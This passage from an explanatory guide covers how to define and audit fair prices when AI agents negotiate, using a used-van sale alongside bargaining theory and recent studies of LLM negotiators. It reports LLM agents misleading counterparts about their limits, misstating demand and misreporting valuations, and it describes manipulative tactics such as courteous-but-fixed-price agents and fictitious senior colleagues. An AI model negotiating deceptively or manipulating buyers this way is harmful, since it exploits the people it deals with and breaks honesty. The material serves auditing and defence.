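Researchers who build negotiating software use these rules to measure fairness by calculating how far an agreement lies from a chosen solution. *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations* (Rubio Bizcaino, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared this measure with others, including the sum of the two utilities, how much the results varied between negotiations, and how long the agents took to agree. Simulated agents, some selfish and others following strategies meant to be fair, bargained over seven issues with ten options each, which allows ten million possible deals. Distance from the bargaining solutions distinguished the two kinds of agent most consistently.

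That result shows that the measure can detect the kind of fairness a programmer has built in, but not that this kind is the right one. Rubio Bizcaino acknowledges that anyone who picks a measure brings in their own view of fairness. The honest sale at $9,700 is $1,700 from the equal-gains price. If the buyer is cautious, it is $1,228 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky price and $1,033 from the Nash price. The distance also doesn't show who lost, since a sale at $6,300 is just as far from the equal-gains price of $8,000, so an auditor should record whether the price was too high or too low.

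*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) presents FDHC, an early method for building an agent that aims for an even split. The paper uses a business-school exercise about a second-hand car. FDHC controls the seller, who can't accept less than $12,500, and the buyer can't pay more than $13,500, so a price of $13,000 gives both equal gains. The agent estimates the surplus from the offers so far and calculates the even split. GPT-3.5 generates five possible offers at a time. A search procedure then looks ahead to find the offer likely to lead closest to that split, using estimates from a second model trained by playing against itself. GPT-3.5 puts the chosen offer into words.

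The training reward favored the agent's own side. Shea and Yu scored each deal by the smaller of the two gains, but made the score negative if the agent got less than an even share. A sale at $13,100 therefore earned a reward, and one at $12,900, equally far from the midpoint, earned a penalty of the same size. They wanted the agent to pursue both fairness and its own profit, as people do.

They then ran 100 negotiations against a buyer controlled by GPT-4. With FDHC as the seller, the buyer's and seller's gains differed by an average of 0.12 of the $1,000 surplus, and they were equal in more than half of the deals. With GPT-4 as the seller, the average difference was 0.57. Yet GPT-4's average price, $12,968, was closer to the midpoint than FDHC's $13,062, because its high and low prices canceled out. An auditor who looked only at average prices would have judged GPT-4 the fairer seller,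 so auditors need to calculate the distance from the midpoint for each deal before averaging.

Shea and Yu also asked 30 people to bargain with both agents. The average difference in gains was 0.30 with FDHC and 0.61 with GPT-4. People paid an average of $13,032 to FDHC and $12,702 to GPT-4, which gave most of the surplus away, so the fairer division cost them $330 more. Participants rated how well each agent negotiated and how human it seemed, but not whether the deal was fair.

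These results exclude some failures. Shea and Yu dropped conversations in which FDHC misread or misstated a price, including every case where it sold below its limit, and dropped GPT-4's sales below the limit to match. They also removed people who walked away from a profitable deal, all of whom were dealing with GPT-4. The results therefore show how the method performs when everything around it works. The models are old, but the design is still useful because its target is explicit. Shea and Yu note that the target could be replaced with the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

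### Asking a model what is fair

Instead of using a formula, a designer might let a language model judge whether a division is fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) audited such judgments by comparing them with people's. In a typical question, four pirates share ten items of treasure. The participant learns what each item is worth to them and which items they received, then says whether the share is acceptable. In the study, 150 people answered ten questions each, and each model received the same 1,500 questions.

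The allocations satisfy different criteria. In an envy-free allocation, nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. In a proportional one, each of the four people gets at least a quarter of the total value, as they see it. Indivisible items often can't be divided in a way that meets these criteria, so there are also weaker ones. Under one of them, envy is acceptable if removing a single item from the other bundle would end it.

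People and models ranked these criteria in much the same order, but the models were stricter. Most accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did and all other allocations less often. The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with people 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller and less capable Phi-4-14B, at 67%.

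The wording of the question mattered a great deal. People said their share was acceptable 73% of the time, but when asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, only 31% chose to keep what they had. The same change in wording lowered Phi-4-14B's rate from 63% to 26%, hardly changed GPT-5.6-Terra's, and raised DeepSeek-R1's from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues examined three models' written reasoning and found that the criterion a model applied depended mostly on the question, except when the allocation was envy-free.

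The audit didn't cover bargaining over a price, so it can't be used to predict how a model would judge the van sale, but it does suggest a risk. When two people divide a sum of money, only an equal split is envy-free or proportional. A buyer's agent that applies either criterion strictly might therefore turn down the van at $8,100, even though the buyer would gladly have paid that. Han and colleagues warn that strict models could block agreements in this way. They recommend having a model report the criterion it applied, but it is safer for an auditor to write the criterion into the standard and use the model only for the arithmetic.

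### Before calling a price fair

People who agree on the facts of a sale can still reach different verdicts on whether the price was fair. Suppose the van sells for $8,500 and the standard allows a margin of $200. If the buyer is cautious, the price passes under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash, but under equal money gains it falls outside the margin by $300. If she could have bought an equivalent van for $9,000, equal gains put the fair price at $7,500, and she has overpaid by $1,000.

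The designer first has to decide whether to count money or utility. For an agent that sells to the public, money is the better choice. An auditor can't observe a buyer's utility, and asking about it would give both sides a reason to misstate it. Counting money also keeps nervous buyers from paying more than confident ones. But it doesn't account for how much a dollar matters to each person, so a designer who cares about need has to add a separate rule, such as a discount for buyers below a certain income.

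Measuring gains in money makes the choice between the three rules less pressing but doesn't remove it. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky still give different results under a price cap, so anyone who chooses Kalai-Smorodinsky must also list the deals that count as possible. Dividing the money gains equally doesn't require that list, but it does require a complete account of what each side gains, including from the service plan and delivery.

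It is harder to decide whether the standard should measure gains from each buyer's actual alternative or from a common one, such as the going rate for similar vans. The standard should also specify which changes in an alternative don't count, such as those the dealer caused. If the designer chooses actual alternatives, a stranded buyer will pay more, and the designer should state this in the standard rather than leave it implied by the word "equal".

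A usable rule might require the agent to settle within $200 of the midpoint between the dealer's best wholesale offer and the price of an equivalent van nearby, counting all fees and extras. If the wholesale offer were $6,000 and the equivalent van cost $9,000, the agent would have to sell for between $7,300 and $7,700. The wholesale offer and the nearby price both come from outside the conversation, so the auditor can check them without relying on the buyer's private limit.

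## Applying the rule when the counterpart's limit is private

An agent can apply a rule based on a wholesale offer and a nearby price without knowing the buyer's limit. If the designer wants the agent to split the actual surplus, the agent needs to know that limit, and the simplest way to learn it is to ask the buyer.

Suppose the agent asks both sides for their limits and sells the van at the midpoint. The dealer truthfully reports $6,000. If the buyer truthfully reports $10,000, she pays $8,000. If she claims her limit is $8,000, she pays $7,000 and keeps $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus. Each dollar she takes off her reported limit saves her 50 cents, as long as her claim stays above the dealer's. The dealer gains in the same way by overstating his limit. If he claims $9,000 while she claims $8,000, the agent finds no surplus to split and the sale falls through, although both would have gained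 from it.

The log again shows an equal split, as it did when the dealer entered a false limit of $9,400. An honest buyer would also pay $1,000 more under the rule than this dishonest one, which is a strange result for a fairness standard.

### How far to understate

A buyer who claims a lower limit pays less if the sale goes through, but the sale is more likely to fail. Chatterjee and Samuelson analyzed this trade-off in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their game, the seller and the buyer each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers, and otherwise there is no sale.

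In the standard example, each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, a seller with limit *s* asks for ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with limit *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12.

For the van, let 0 stand for $4,000 and 1 for $12,000. The dealer's limit of $6,000 is then 0.25, so he asks for 0.417, or $7,333. The buyer's limit of $10,000 is 0.75, so she offers 0.583, or $8,667. They trade at $8,000, the same price as if both had been honest, because their misstatements cancel out.

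The buyer has no reason to change her offer of $8,667. As far as she knows, the dealer's offer could be anywhere between $6,000 and $11,333. Offering one more dollar would give her an extra 1 in 5,333 chance of a sale in which she gains $1,333, which is worth 25 cents. It would also raise the price by 50 cents in the half of cases where she would have bought anyway, which costs her 25 cents on average.

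Some profitable sales fail as a result. If the buyer's limit were $7,500, she would offer $7,000, the dealer would still ask for $7,333, and they would lose a surplus of $1,500. In this example, the two sides trade only when the gap between their limits is at least $2,000, a quarter of the range. That rules out 44% of the profitable sales. Since those sales offer the smallest gains, the two sides still realize 84% of the possible gains (9/64 out of 1/6 on the 0-to-1 scale).

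Splitting the offers equally doesn't always split the surplus equally. A dealer with a limit of $4,000 would ask for $6,000, and a buyer with a limit of $8,000 would offer $7,333. They would trade at the midpoint, $6,667, which gives the buyer only a third of the surplus.

### Why a cleverer procedure does not help

No other bargaining procedure realizes more than 84% of the gains in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* as part of a more general result. In their model, one seller and one buyer of a single item each know their own limit but not the other's. The two limits are independent, and each can take any value within some range. The ranges overlap, so a profitable deal may or may not exist. Both people value money linearly and can refuse to take part if they expect to lose. Under these conditions, no procedure leads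 to a sale whenever the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, unless an outsider adds money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers and any other set of rules. If two people told a computer their limits, it could do for them whatever they would have done under those rules. If either could gain by lying to the computer, that person could also have gained by acting differently under the original rules. So Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to study procedures in which both sides report their limits and do best by being honest.

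The proof calculates how much a buyer must gain for honesty to be in her interest. Compare a buyer whose limit is $9,000 with one whose limit is $9,100. If the second buyer reports $9,000, she gets the van as often as the first and at the same price, but it is worth $100 more to her. She will report $9,100 only if she gains at least as much by doing so. When every profitable sale goes through, a buyer who reports $9,000 gets the van whenever the dealer's limit is lower, which happens 62.5% of the time if his limit is equally likely to be anything from $4,000 to $12,000. The second buyer must therefore expect to gain at least 62.5% of $100, or $62.50, more than the first.

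Adding up these steps from $4,000 shows that a buyer with a limit of $10,000 must expect to gain $2,250. Buyers must expect to gain $1,333 on average, and by the same reasoning so must sellers. But the surplus averages only $1,333 per pair, counting pairs with no profitable deal as zero, so an outsider would have to provide another $1,333.

Whether efficient trade is possible depends on the conditions. If everyone knew that the dealer would accept $7,000 and the buyer would pay it, a fixed price of $7,000 would always lead to a sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that people value money linearly. They find that efficient trade can be possible if people want the item more as they get richer and their preferences don't depend too strongly on what only they know.

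### One dealer and two possible buyers

Even when a deal is sure to be profitable, an equal split may be impossible. Suppose everyone knows that the dealer's limit is $6,000 and that the buyer's is equally likely to be $7,000 or $10,000. The agent can't tell which limit the buyer has.

If the buyer's limit could be either $7,000 or $10,000, the agent might use the average, $8,500. The midpoint between that and the dealer's limit of $6,000 is $7,250, so a buyer with a limit of $7,000 would leave and the $1,000 surplus would be lost. The agent could instead charge $6,500, which is fair to that buyer because it splits the surplus equally. But at that price, a buyer with a limit of $10,000 would get $3,500 of the $4,000 surplus, leaving the dealer with an eighth.

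The seller also can't get half the surplus on average without losing a buyer. The surplus averages $2,500, so he would have to charge $7,250 to make his half, $1,250. The highest price both buyers would accept is $7,000, which earns him only $1,000.

The agent could split the surplus equally with both kinds of buyer if it sometimes refused to sell. It would charge $8,000 to a buyer who reports $10,000 and $6,500 to one who reports $7,000, but turn away 43% of the buyers who report $7,000. A buyer with a limit of $10,000 would gain $2,000 by being honest. By lying, she would have a 57% chance of gaining $3,500, which is worth no more on average. The refusals would have to be random and final, or buyers would come back. This standard would be hard to defend to the buyers turned away, who would lose a deal that both sides want only to keep others honest.

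### Posted prices

Under a posted price, someone fixes the price in advance and the sale goes ahead only if both sides agree to it. Neither side can change the price by misstating its limit, so neither has a reason to misstate it. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only procedure that gives each side a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does.

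A posted price helps someone who bargains with an AI. The van buyer only has to know whether she would rather have the van or the money. To choose the right sealed offer, she would have to know what limits dealers usually have and how they misstate them, while the agent may already know the equivalent facts about buyers from thousands of sales.

Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved the result without some of the earlier technical conditions, allowing for a price drawn at random. They also describe a procedure in which both sides report their limits and the price is the midpoint, but the sale goes ahead only with a probability proportional to the gap between the reports. On the range from $4,000 to $12,000, the honest van buyer would have a 50% chance of buying at $8,000, for an average gain of $1,000. If she claimed a limit of $8,000, she would have only a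 25% chance of buying at $7,000, for an average gain of $750. So she does best by being honest, and every completed sale splits the surplus equally. But on average each side gains exactly what it would if a computer drew a price at random from the range and asked both whether they accepted it, so the procedure is only an apparent exception to the result.

The person who sets the posted price must have no stake in it. If the dealer could choose one price for the two possible buyers, he would choose $10,000, which earns him $2,000 on average, rather than $7,000, which earns him $1,000. A fixed price also splits the surplus differently depending on the parties' limits. At $8,000, a buyer with a limit of $10,000 gets half the surplus from a dealer with a limit of $6,000, but a buyer with a limit of $8,500 gets only a fifth.

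*Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) presents a procedure that produces larger average gains than any posted price, but some of the buyer's payment may go to neither party. A marketplace operator could give that money to charity but should not keep it, because the operator would then profit from a larger difference between what buyers pay and what dealers receive.

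### Keeping the limits secret from each other

A trusted intermediary could collect both limits and announce only the price. Secure computation can do the same without an intermediary, using cryptography to calculate the price without showing either party's limit to the other. Both methods address a reasonable fear of disclosing a limit, since in Liu's tests a counterpart that learned the other side's limit offered exactly that amount.

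Neither method checks whether the figures are true, so the buyer can still enter $8,000. Setting the price at the midpoint also reveals the dealer's figure to her. If she enters $8,000 and the price comes out at $7,000, she can work out that the dealer entered $6,000. This matters mainly if she can then refuse the price and start haggling.

An intermediary may also have interests of its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximize his profit if the two sides could trade only through him. In their 0-to-1 example, he pays the seller the buyer's limit minus ½ and charges the buyer the seller's limit plus ½. With the van, he would pay the dealer $6,000, charge the buyer $10,000 and keep the whole $4,000. He would also prevent every sale in which the gap between the limits was less than $4,000.

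The following figures compare the procedures when both limits are equally likely to be anything from $4,000 to $12,000.

| Procedure | Profitable sales that go through | Possible gains realized |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, price at the midpoint | 56% | 84% |
| Posted price of $8,000 | 50% | 75% |
| Midpoint of reported limits, with random refusals | 33% | 50% |
| Broker who maximizes his profit | 25% | 50%, of which he keeps half |

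An operator could avoid these losses if people joined before they knew their limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in which every profitable sale goes through without a subsidy, but some people expect to lose once they know their own limit. Professional traders might agree to that for a year, since their gains and losses would average out, but a private buyer who needs one van would refuse.

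### Working out the limit from what the buyer says

The agent could estimate the buyer's limit instead of asking for it. Shea and Yu's agent did this using the offers made so far. The agent in the van sale could also use the buyer's remarks about the delivery contract or the van across town, or data from outside the conversation, such as her address and past purchases.

If the agent overestimates the buyer's limit, she pays more. An estimate of $11,000, for example, would raise her price from $8,000 to $8,500. If the agent estimates well from conversation, buyers who talk freely about how much they need a van will pay more than those who say little. Once buyers learn this, they will start to invent offers of cheaper vans. Data from outside the conversation is harder to fake, but the buyer may not know that the agent has it, in which case she can't correct it. The rule against using such data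 in the agent's arguments should therefore also cover how it sets prices.

The larger problem is that an agent needs the same knowledge to split the surplus equally as to take all of it. Suppose a program sets the price at $6,000 + *k* × (estimated limit − $6,000). With *k* at 0.5 and an accurate estimate, the van costs $8,000. If the dealer raises *k* to 0.95, the van costs $9,800, yet the buyer still accepts and the conversation could be the same.

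A buyer can benefit when the dealer doesn't know her limit. Suppose the dealer's cost is $6,000, and four in five buyers have a limit of $7,000 while the rest have a limit of $10,000. A profit-maximizing dealer who can't tell them apart charges everyone $7,000, because he earns $1,000 per buyer that way and would average only $800 by charging $10,000. A buyer with the higher limit then pays $3,000 less than she would have accepted. If the dealer's agent can recognize her, it can charge her almost $10,000. A designer who gives the agent this ability for the sake of fairness therefore has to be sure that nobody will use it for profit. An auditor would have to inspect the pricing program as well as the transcript, and may find no *k* to inspect if a language model sets prices without a separate program.

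*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested how ten recent models use such knowledge. Two copies of a model bargained over one item, each instructed to maximize its own gain. In one condition they learned only whether a profitable price existed, and in another both exact limits. The researchers scored each negotiation by its Nash product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. The van sale at $9,700 would score 0.28.

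In negotiations of up to six messages, access to the exact limits lowered the average score of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from 0.77 to 0.57. It raised the score of GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, from 0.71 to 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains equally when it had both limits. All of these models could have calculated the midpoint, so the differences reflect how they used the information. A dealer's agent told to be fair might behave better than one told to maximize its gain, but the experiment didn't test that.

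A model that shares equally in one setting may not do so in another. Erdogan and colleagues also ran a market in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the ranking of everyone's limits, but 64.1% when they knew the exact limits, because they demanded so much that profitable trades failed.

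These results favor telling the agents only whether a deal is possible. A secure computation could do this, which would keep them negotiating without giving either side a figure to exploit. But it should run only once per sale, because a buyer who could keep entering different limits would soon find the dealer's.

### What language models do without the limit

Some models come close to an equal split on average even when neither side knows the other's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents bargained over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In each round both sent a message and an offer, and they traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's offer reached the seller's, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Each model negotiated 80 times against a copy of itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the average difference between the two sides' gains was at most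 6% of the surplus. The seller gained more than the buyer with GPT-5.5, by 12% of the surplus, and with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, by 19%.

These averages may hide uneven deals that cancel out, and the agents weren't candid in reaching them. A language model rated their honesty about their limits from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. The average ratings for buyers and sellers were all between 0.96 and 1.81. They misled each other, and much of the effect apparently canceled out, as with the van in the sealed-offer example.

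A dealer could train this habit out of his agent. Training agents on profit made them better bargainers but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the results favored the seller and their total gain fell.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) tests private information in a more complicated deal. A retailer buys stock from a supplier, and only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. The study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

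The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of those negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because a profitable deal always existed, as it did with the groceries. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the extra rounds would reduce the parties' gains if waiting cost them money.

Some buyers misstated their demand in much the way a split rule would encourage. In an analysis of the agents' strategies, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in about 14% of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in about 1%. Low-demand buyers more often tried to show that they were telling the truth.

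Under the same kind of instructions, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Shares also depended heavily on patience, which the researchers set by telling both agents how fast each side's gains would shrink with delay. The buyer got 40% when the seller was much more patient, compared with a benchmark of about 13%, and 71% when the buyer was more patient, compared with a benchmark of about 91%. These results were closer to an equal split than the benchmark, but still favored the more patient side. An operator who relied on this tendency would get a different division after changing the model's supplier or a number in its instructions. The researchers also told both agents in the prompts that whoever makes the proposal gets the larger share, which may have affected what the agents proposed.

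*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) tested whether agents are honest when honesty is the best strategy. Three agents bid in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The winner valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

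The right bidder won every time with both models, so an auditor who checked only the results would have missed the difference between them. Both models are small by current standards and come from one developer, and 30 repetitions of one auction are weak evidence about other auctions. But the experiment does show that an agent may not report honestly even when a rule makes honesty its best strategy. An operator who relies on such a rule has to compare what the agents report with the values they were given.

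Albayaydh and Zhao also had two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Total value is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Halving both goods looks fair but produces only 75% of that maximum. In the negotiations that succeeded, the smaller model averaged 75% to 78% of the maximum and the larger 76% to 84%. The van agent could make the same mistake if it split the cost of delivery and repairs item by item, without learning that the buyer can collect the van herself but badly needs new tires.

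### Prices the buyer cannot influence

The agent can instead set the price without using the buyer's limit, so the buyer gains nothing by claiming a lower one and the agent has no reason to study her. It could add a fixed $1,500 to the dealer's best wholesale offer, which gives $7,500, or take the midpoint between that offer and the $9,000 price of an equivalent van, which gives the same result.

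The dealer can still influence the price. If he sets the markup, he will choose it for profit, so the marketplace operator should set it. He could also get a friendly wholesaler to write him a high offer, so the rule should use several independent offers. If every dealer's agent bases its price on the others' asking prices, one increase can spread to all of them. Prices from completed sales are safer, although they will also rise over time if most sales are overpriced.

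A buyer with a limit of $7,000 won't pay $7,500 for a van, even though the dealer would gain from selling it to her for less. The dealer's agent can't lower its price for anyone who claims that limit, because other buyers would soon claim it too. It could accept evidence that is hard to fake, such as a dated written offer from another dealer. It could also offer the van for $6,800 to anyone willing to wait a month, though the wait itself would benefit nobody. A buyer with a limit of $10,000 would still pay $7,500 today if waiting cost her more than $700, and a buyer with a limit of $7,000 would wait if it cost her less than $200.

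If the dealer would accept $6,000, a price of $7,500 gives 62.5% of the surplus to a buyer with a limit of $10,000 but 25% to one with a limit of $8,000. The standard should therefore require a "reference price" and avoid the words "equal split", because the auditor can't check whether the split is equal. The dealer can publish the wholesale offers and nearby prices behind the figure. This costs him little as long as his agent really can't go below $7,500, since a buyer who knows he would accept $6,000 still can't bargain the agent down to that.

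## Detecting a fair-seeming process that sells lopsided deals

When a marketplace lets agents bargain over the price instead of using a reference price, good treatment can help sell a bad deal. The dealer's agent might ask the buyer what she thinks, thank her, explain its reasons and offer her the van for $9,600. She may accept partly because the agent was so considerate. An auditor needs a way to distinguish this agent from an equally courteous one whose price the buyer would accept even if she knew how it divided the surplus.

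### Asked for an opinion after the decision

In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students did a work task and an experimenter set their workload. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) considers it perhaps the most direct evidence on whether having a say can satisfy people even when it changes nothing.

One group had no chance to comment. A second group heard a demanding schedule that the experimenter called tentative, gave their views, and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told the third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their comments. He heard them out and calmly repeated the decision.

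The second group gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because the schedule had moved their way. But the third group's ratings were also significantly higher than those of the students who had no say. The third group even felt they had more control, although the experimenter had told them that nothing would change. Lind and his coauthors expected the effect to be even more likely when a decision maker hides that he will ignore what people tell him. The van agent could easily do this by asking for the buyer's opinion without mentioning that its price is fixed.

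Some students may not have believed the experimenter. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) reports that people who speak after a decision often think they may still influence the result.

### Expecting to win

Hildreth and his coauthors wanted to know whether having a say makes people more hopeful even when it can't improve everyone's chances. They suspected it might because, in earlier research, people gave themselves a 70% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about television comedies but a 6% chance in one about Amazonian plants. These people overlooked that an easy quiz is just as easy for the opponent.

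In the first of two experiments, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box. The experimenters told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas were creative. The others were told that people normally got this opportunity, but that they would write about their hometowns instead. The experimenters chose the winners at random without grading the ideas, so nothing anyone wrote could affect who won.

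Students who had made their case expected to do better than the others, scoring 0.21 against −0.30 on a combined measure of expectations with an average of zero. They also rated the procedure as slightly fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Both effects appeared again in a second experiment with 355 people.

The higher expectations did not explain the higher fairness ratings. In the second experiment, feeling respected did explain them, but only when people who had a say were compared with people who knew they had missed the chance to have one that others normally got. So having a say seems to make a procedure feel fairer and, separately, to make people expect a better result.

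The second effect could matter more in the van sale. If the agent asks a buyer for her views, she may expect a discount and stop looking at other vans. Unlike the students, she may be right to expect one, because her remarks could lower the price. She is mistaken only if the agent would make the same offers whatever she wrote.

Hildreth and colleagues warn organizations that inviting people to make their case and then giving it no weight may backfire, because it raises hopes that the outcome then disappoints. Their second experiment gives little support to this warning, since losers who had made their case reacted better to the experience than losers who had not. People who deal with the same organization every month might learn to distrust its invitations to speak, but someone who buys a van once in ten years has little chance to learn this.

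However, ratings of the whole experience differed more between winners and losers, who averaged 6.17 and 5.51, than between people with and without a say. An agent therefore can't count on courtesy to make people accept whatever price it offers.

### The charge of false consciousness

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". The wish to be heard and respected helps a divided society cooperate, but it also makes it easier for whoever controls the money and the procedures to exploit people.

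Some critics describe the danger as false consciousness, a Marxist term for workers' ignorance of how capitalism really treats them. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen argued in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their workers, may offer workers a limited say to win their loyalty. Craig Haney argued in "Let Them Eat Due Process" (1991) that Americans' preoccupation with procedure distracts them from large and lasting inequalities. Dennis Fox (1993) accused psychologists of making the same mistake by studying procedures and neglecting outcomes.

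MacCoun also describes two people who tried to use the effect. At a settlement conference, the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and had her sit in the witness chair. After telling her story, she agreed to the settlement. The other person, an insurance executive, asked MacCoun and a fellow researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. A sales bot uses much the same technique when it says it will consult a senior colleague who doesn't exist.

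Lind and colleagues surveyed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. Whether the workers sued was more closely related to how they felt their employer had treated them at the dismissal than to how much they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that an employer could save $13,200 per dismissal if workers felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. Some of those savings would come from avoiding pointless lawsuits, but some could come from workers with good claims who never sued.

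### What people want from a hearing

The main reply to the critics is Lind and Tyler's view that people value respectful treatment for its own sake. On that view, the plaintiff in the empty courtroom may have got what she wanted. But unless we know what she would have got at trial, we can't tell whether the judge helped her or persuaded her to settle for less.

New Jersey provides better evidence for this reply. In the 1980s the state began to require arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to divert cases from trial. Either side could still reject the award. Instead, the requirement mostly diverted cases from private settlement, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. In surveys, litigants most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and rated this above winning or keeping costs down. They sought the hearing before they knew the result, so it is hard to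 argue that it merely distracted them from a bad one.

Another reply is that calling people's satisfaction false is condescending. An auditor needs grounds for telling a contented buyer that she has been fooled. MacCoun answers that researchers can look for the mistake without a theory of justice, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually did. If a buyer believes that her arguments brought the price down and they did not, she is mistaken, whether or not the price was fair.

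The timing of the auditor's questions also matters. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would get them the best outcome, but after the outcome they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. MacCoun sees two possible explanations. People may adjust their views to accept what has happened, or they may overestimate their own self-interest until they experience the procedure. An auditor who surveys van buyers only after the sale can't tell which explanation is right.

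The critics and their opponents can both be right about the same sale. The buyer may value the agent's courtesy, but few buyers would knowingly pay $1,600 above the midpoint for it.

### Defending a deal already made

After signing, the buyer has another reason to think well of the deal. *Justifying Bad Deals* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2020) describes people who kept to bad contracts. In the housing crash, some American homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth kept paying, even though they could have saved hundreds of thousands of dollars by walking away. Employees in California turned down better jobs because their contracts forbade them to work for competitors, although those clauses were plainly unenforceable. Attachment to a home or fear of a lawsuit could explain some of these decisions.

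Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation is that people find it comforting to believe that contracts are fair and that agreement means something, especially when they have little control over the terms. She tested this in two survey experiments that varied whether a term was enforceable, what consequences it had, and whether it was traditional or new. People were more likely to call the status quo good and fair when these details put them under more pressure to accept it. The tendency was stronger among those who described themselves as more conservative.

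She studied standard contracts that people can only take or leave. A buyer who haggled over the van may feel even more attached to the deal because she helped shape it, but the experiments did not test bargained prices.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found in four studies that clauses people had not read when they signed still harmed them after they discovered the seller's deception. They were inclined to blame themselves for not reading and less inclined to challenge the deal. If the van agent promises a free service and the contract says otherwise, the buyer may never complain. An auditor who waits for complaints may miss such deals, and one who asks for opinions only after the sale is asking people who already have reasons to defend what they signed.

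### Four acceptance rates

An auditor might look for manipulation in the acceptance rates. In an invented example, every buyer will pay at most $10,000, and an operator tests a curt and a courteous version of the agent at two prices. At $8,000 the surplus is split equally, and at $9,600 the dealer gets 90% of it.

| | $8,000 (equal split) | $9,600 (90/10 split) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who accept from the curt agent | 90% | 30% |
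| Buyers who accept from the courteous agent | 95% | 70% |
| Dealer's average gain per buyer, curt agent | $1,800 | $1,080 |
| Dealer's average gain per buyer, courteous agent | $1,900 | $2,520 |

Courtesy raises acceptance by 5 percentage points at the fair price of $8,000 and by 40 at the lopsided price of $9,600. The increase is smaller at the fair price partly because 90% of buyers already accepted it, which left little room for improvement. But courtesy also has a larger effect on the odds of acceptance at the lopsided price. It roughly doubles the odds at $8,000, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and multiplies them by more than five at $9,600.

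Replacing the curt agent with the courteous one also raises the dealer's most profitable price from $8,000 to $9,600. With the curt agent, too many buyers walk away from the higher price. When the dealer makes the switch and raises his price, buyers' average gain drops from $1,800 to $280, counting those who leave with nothing.

This pattern doesn't prove that the courtesy is a sales trick. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the same interaction in workplaces and courts, where many of the procedures were presumably sincere. An agent that asks $9,600 could produce these same four numbers whether it truly weighs what buyers tell it and gives its real reasons, or just writes equally pleasant messages. Buyers see only the messages, so their decisions can't show whether the agent is sincere.

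The pattern is still a useful warning sign. If courtesy adds 40 points at the prices that are worst for buyers, an auditor should find out what the agent does with buyers' comments, where its reasons come from, and whether buyers know what they are accepting.

### Replaying the conversation

The first check is whether anything the buyer said changed an offer. The transcript alone can mislead. Suppose the buyer mentions the van across town, and the agent thanks her for raising it and comes down from $9,700 to $9,550. Her comment seems to have won her $150, but the agent may lower its price by $150 after every second message, regardless of its content. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, the second group also saw the schedule change after they spoke, but the experimenters had planned that change.

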